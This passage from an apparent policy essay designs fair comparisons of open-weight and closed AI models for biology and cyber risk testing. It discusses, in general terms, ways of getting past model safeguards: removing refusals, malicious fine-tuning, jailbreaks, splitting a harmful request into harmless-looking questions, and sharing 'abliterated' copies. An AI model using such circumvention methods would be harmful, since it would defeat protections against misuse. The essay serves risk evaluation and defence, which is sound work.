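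| RAND, several open models | not stated in the interview | not stated in the interview | "quite comparable" | unknown |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | closed with filters off; open as released | developer's recommended settings for GLM-5.2 | 4 to 9 points in general science; six months overall | unknown for biology |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | open models with few refusals | no special elicitation of open models | four to seven months in cybersecurity | slightly too large for cybersecurity; unknown for biology |
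| Epoch AI | many models on a general index | varies by benchmark | four months in general ability | unknown for biology |

In the biology rows, closed models lead by the most on tasks that a model carries out on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments and analysing data, and by the least on SecureBio's question tests. Some of this difference comes from the choice of models, since Kimi K3 would trail by more if it were compared with a newer closed model.

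Tests outside biology also show a larger gap on long tasks. On CAISI's scale, GLM-5.2 trailed by 180 to 300 points on the four tests that require long work with tools, and by around 100 on the two sets of science questions. AISI found a longer lag on its simulated network attack than on its short tasks, though it considers the attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the attack's 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If it couldn't keep the plan going, open models would probably have similar trouble with long computer-based tasks in biology, and a test made up of questions wouldn't reveal it.

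## Which comparison answers which question, and how could it be made fair?

Whether to treat two models identically depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Equal elicitation losses cancel in the formula for the measured gap, so they suit a comparison of the models' own abilities. An evaluator who wants to know what people can get from the models should instead copy the unequal conditions those people work under. People can retrain an open model themselves but usually can't retrain a closed one, so a test that retrains both or neither doesn't match what an attacker would face.

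### Matching the versions to the question

| Question | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user get today? | as released | as released |
| What can the models do at most? | helpful-only | safeguards removed, then trained further on biology |
| What can a given attacker get? | whatever that attacker can reach, including through jailbreaks | the best copy that the attacker can make or find, and can run |

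To show what an ordinary user gets, the evaluator should count refusals as wrong answers and run the open model the way that user would. For many users, that means through a hosted service, which may add its own filters.

Companies that host open models also care about the released version. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the safety firm Gray Swan that compares how open and closed models behave by default, including how often they follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder, says a company hosting an open model wants to know it behaves reasonably without extra work. Testing a stripped copy wouldn't show how the released version behaves.

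To find the most the models can do, the evaluator has to eliminate refusals from both. The pairing in the table still favours the open model, because only the open model gets extra biology training. The evaluator should therefore report two scores for the open model, one with its safeguards removed but before the extra training, and one after it. The first score gives a fairer comparison of ability with a helpful-only model, and the second estimates the open model's ceiling. A closed model's developer could complete the comparison by giving its own model the same training.

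How much an attacker can get from a model depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing the attacker by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Otherwise, an evaluator could look at the scores first and then choose an attacker who made the gap look large or small.

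The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users run models unaltered and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a model developer's. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study belongs near the top of this scale, so its scores don't show what a skilled developer with one server could achieve.

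These attackers also differ in the hardware they can use. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports on a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. On a general index of ability, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model. The gap was 10 points for the best open model that fits on one server and 23 points for the best that fits on one graphics processor. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 accelerator chips.

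Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but these hardware figures don't make open models look better. They cover general ability, and the figures for biology could differ. An attacker can also rent hardware, so the budget in the attacker's profile matters more than the equipment they own.

### The positions of SaferAI, OpenAI and RAND's authors

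SaferAI considered GLM-5.2's lack of refusals together with its capability. That makes sense for judging risk, because if two models are equally knowledgeable, the one that answers dangerous questions is more useful to an attacker. But how much safeguards should count depends on the attacker. An open model's refusals may stop an ordinary user but hardly delay someone who can download a copy with the refusals removed. A single score that combined capability with safeguards could be right for one of these people and badly wrong for the other. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* handles this better because it measures accuracy and compliance separately.

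OpenAI's helpful-only o3 is a reasonable upper limit on what an attacker could get from a closed model. Wallace and colleagues had in mind attackers who get around the safeguards with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into questions that look harmless separately. A helpful-only model is less suitable as the only baseline for judging what an open release adds, because many attackers can't get that much out of the closed model.

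The proper baseline for measuring what a new open model adds is the best model the attacker could already get. Suppose that a new open model scores 60 with its safeguards removed, and the best older open model scores 55 with its safeguards removed. A helpful-only closed model scores 65, but a certain novice gets only 30 from its public version. If that novice could already download a copy of the older open model without safeguards, the new release adds 5 points. It would seem to add nothing if compared with the helpful-only model, and 30 points if compared with the public closed model. Wallace and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by also comparing gpt-oss with other open models.

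The RAND paper argues that evaluators should stop using methods designed for closed models to test open ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, led by Stephen Casper of MIT, who also co-wrote the RAND paper, calls for testing open models after fine-tuning and other alterations. It warns that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make their models look safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that assessing an open model's worst case requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Testing altered versions is the right approach for a release decision, because the developer can't take the weights back.

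The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends judging an open model by its worst case and also treating it as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a closed one. If a tester has already altered the model and measured the result, lowering the threshold to allow for alteration counts the same risk twice. A somewhat lower threshold might still make sense, because more people can get hold of an open model.

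### RAND's review of current practice

Only one of the 37 open-weight families in RAND's May 2026 review met all four of the practices that Paskov and colleagues call "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4). RAND's summary doesn't spell out the four practices or name the family. Casper's other paper gives some idea of what its authors would look for. It recommends testing models after fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, and less familiar alterations such as pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and merging, which combines two models into one.

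The family that passed could be gpt-oss, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. This is a guess, since the review may have set different requirements.

One family in 37 is under 3 percent. A review like this presumably depends on what developers publish, so the share that run such tests could be higher. Even so, nearly all open models lack a published worst-case score to compare with the score of a helpful-only closed model.

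### Few people can retrain a model, but many can download one

A serious objection to testing open models at their most dangerous is that a worst-case score may overstate what a typical attacker could do. Bengio and colleagues remain concerned about highly motivated attackers, but note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the largest models take so much computing to run and fine-tune that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

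The reply, also found in the same framework, is that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without altering anything themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on these risks, Casper told his audience to search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (edited to remove refusals) models. The search turned up some 7,000. Many may be small, outdated or near-duplicates, so the count is a poor guide to how many capable stripped models exist, but it does show that sharing stripped models is common.

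It takes only one willing person. If n people can each strip a certain model, and each has an independent chance s of doing so and publishing the copy, the chance that at least one copy appears is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>.

If 300 people are capable of altering an open model and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so (both invented figures), the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. Cost is unlikely to deter all of them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, even models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to alter. A model as large as Kimi K3 would presumably cost far more to alter, but only the first person to do it has to pay.

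The reply is weaker for biology training, because that takes data and expertise as well as computing, and a group that had spent a million dollars preparing an attack would have good reason not to share the model. But Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for ordinary science could also produce dangerous skills as a by-product. A research group might publish an open model trained for vaccine work, and someone else could then remove its refusals.

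Evaluators should therefore assume that even an unskilled attacker can get a copy of an open model with its safeguards removed, provided they can run it or pay someone to host it. They should assume that only funded teams can get a model with extra biology training, unless a suitable one is already public. Evaluators can check these assumptions by looking for altered copies online and testing the best ones. This costs much less than making an altered copy themselves, but it measures only what people have shared so far.

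### A fairer test, step by step

The evaluator would first write down the question, a description of any attacker, and how refusals will count. They would then divide the test questions into a practice set, for adjusting prompts and training, and a held-out set for the final scores. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on easier hacking challenges, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. In biology, the held-out questions should also be unpublished, like the protocols in TroubleshootingBench.

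The held-out set has to be large enough to detect the gap. Suppose two models each get about half the questions right. If their results were independent, the evaluator would need about 770 questions to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If only one of the two is right on a quarter of the questions, comparing them question by question reduces the number needed to about 380. Under the same assumption, World-Class Biology, with its 96 questions, would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

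The evaluator would then test three versions of the closed model (as released, with filters off, and as a helpful-only model) and three of the open model (as released, with its safeguards removed, and after biology training). Each version should get the same budget of money and staff time for finding good prompts and settings. Giving every model the same prompt might favor one of them, although it would be easier.

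Evaluators should take the same care when removing safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) describes research in this area as fragmented, with studies using different attacks, attackers and measures of success. It cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred. The tester's effort may therefore affect the result at least as much as the choice of model. A removal method that works well on one model can damage another, so the evaluator should adjust it separately for each open model and record how much effort that took.

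The results should appear as a curve of score against effort instead of a single number. Wallace and colleagues drew such a curve for hacking, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. From it they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. They thought this number of attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

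Curves for two models can cross. In an invented example, a cheap open model scores 55 and an expensive closed one 50 when the user can spend one dollar per question. At 100 dollars per question, the open model scores 60 and the closed one 68. An evaluator who tested at only one of these budgets would miss that the ranking reverses at the other. The horizontal axis should show whatever limits the user, which will often be money.

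All final runs should take place within a few days of each other, since providers change their filters. The evaluator should run every model with the same scaffold, and could run each model again with the scaffold its developer recommends to see whether the shared one put it at a disadvantage. The evaluator would record each attempt as right, wrong, refused or broken off for another reason, and publish the counts so that readers could calculate the bounds themselves. The automated grader should not come from the same family as any model in the comparison.

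### What the results might look like

The table gives invented results, in percent, for one closed and one open model on the same held-out questions. To keep the example simple, no run ended early, and whenever the models answered, they answered as well as they could.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, as released | 42 | 18 | 40 | 42 to 82 |
| Closed, filters off | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 to 70 |
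| Closed, helpful-only | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Open, as released | 54 | 36 | 10 | 54 to 64 |
| Open, safeguards removed | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58 |
| Open, also trained on biology | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63 |

An ordinary user would do better with the open model, which leads by 12 points when both models are tested as released. But the closed model is more capable. It leads by 10 points when neither model refuses, and still leads by 5 after the open model is trained on biology.

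Safeguards lower the closed model's score by 26 points, 18 through filters and 8 through trained refusals, but lower the open model's by only 4. The closed model leads by 10 points when neither model has safeguards, so its released version trails by 12 (10 − 26 + 4 = −12). The released open model therefore scores higher entirely because its safeguards block fewer answers.

The same table covers more than one attacker. A novice who can't get past the closed model's safeguards, but can download and run an open model with its safeguards removed, would get 42 from the closed model and 58 from the open one. A funded team might train the open model and evade the closed model's filters but not its trained refusals. Both attackers would choose the open model, but the choice would hardly matter to the funded team, which would get 63 from the open model and 60 from the closed one.

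Outsiders with access only to the released versions could tell very little about how the models' abilities compare. Based on the bounds in the table, the closed model might be anywhere from 22 points behind the open one to 28 points ahead. If the provider turned its filters off for them, the range would shrink to between 4 points behind and 16 ahead, so filters-off access is very useful even when the developer won't share a helpful-only model.

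Removing refusals from a real model could also damage its capabilities and distort these figures, so the evaluator would also have to compare the altered and released versions on the questions both answered.

### What it would cost

Six versions, three budget levels, three repeats and 400 questions make 21,600 attempts, half on each model. If each attempt were an agent task costing as much as AISI's hacking tasks did with Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closed model's runs would cost $135,000 and the open model's about $3,000. Short questions would be much cheaper. A government institute could afford the agent tasks, but many university groups could not.

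Training costs more. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and spending that much on each of the three open rivals in its study would cost at least $3 million for the rivals alone. Even then the test would not be exhaustive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training method, and that trying every combination would take a prohibitive amount of computing.

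Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, discuss how much testing regulators can reasonably demand. Under European Union law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. For an evaluation, this means that it must provide useful information about risk, that no lighter test would work as well, and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, published a summary titled *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which lists computing, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens.

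By that standard, full malicious fine-tuning would be hard to justify for every open model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those level with it, and lighter tests for those well below it. But evaluators need to know how a model compares with the frontier before they choose the test, and a model that refuses many questions can look weaker than it is. They could sensibly start by removing refusals and adding a browser, which produced most of gpt-oss's gains in biology. Biology training could wait until a model came close to a danger threshold or to the best open model already available.

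Such a two-stage test could miss a model that improves unusually fast with training. A short training run on a small amount of biology data would give some warning. If the score was still rising steeply at the end, a longer run would be justified.

### Access, and the danger of the altered model

Some of the versions this test needs can't be bought. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed its weights. An outside team could run the whole open half of this test but would depend on the developer for two of the three closed versions. If developers refused, the team could publish bounds, which would at least show how much the missing access mattered.

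A government body such as CAISI, which has already tested closed models with their filters off, is the most likely candidate to run both halves of the comparison. It would also need access to helpful-only versions, or the developers would have to run its held-out questions on those versions under its supervision. Once a developer has the questions, though, the evaluator can no longer be sure that they will stay out of future training data.

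The best time to test an open model is before its weights are public. According to the framework it co-wrote, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai gave wider access through an API, and it released the weights last. A similar staged release would let outside testers try to remove a model's safeguards while its developer could still delay releasing the weights. The testers would need the weights, or a secure way to alter them on the developer's machines, because prompting a model can't show what it would do after retraining.

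The test also creates a danger, because a model with its refusals removed and expert training in biology is what an attacker would most like to steal. Wallace and colleagues prudently withheld their altered weights and described their methods only in general terms, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained the model as hard as a real attacker would. An independent team could check this inside the developer's secure systems without taking a copy of the model.

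Some versions are more dangerous to create than others. Another stripped copy adds little danger if similar copies of the same model are already online. A biology-trained model could save a thief the most expensive part of the work, and a helpful-only copy of a leading closed model might be more capable than anything an attacker could download. Testers can reduce these risks, but not eliminate them, by isolating the machines, limiting access and deleting the weights afterwards. It is safer to skip biology training if it would probably add only a few points and the stripped model is far below any level that would change the release decision.
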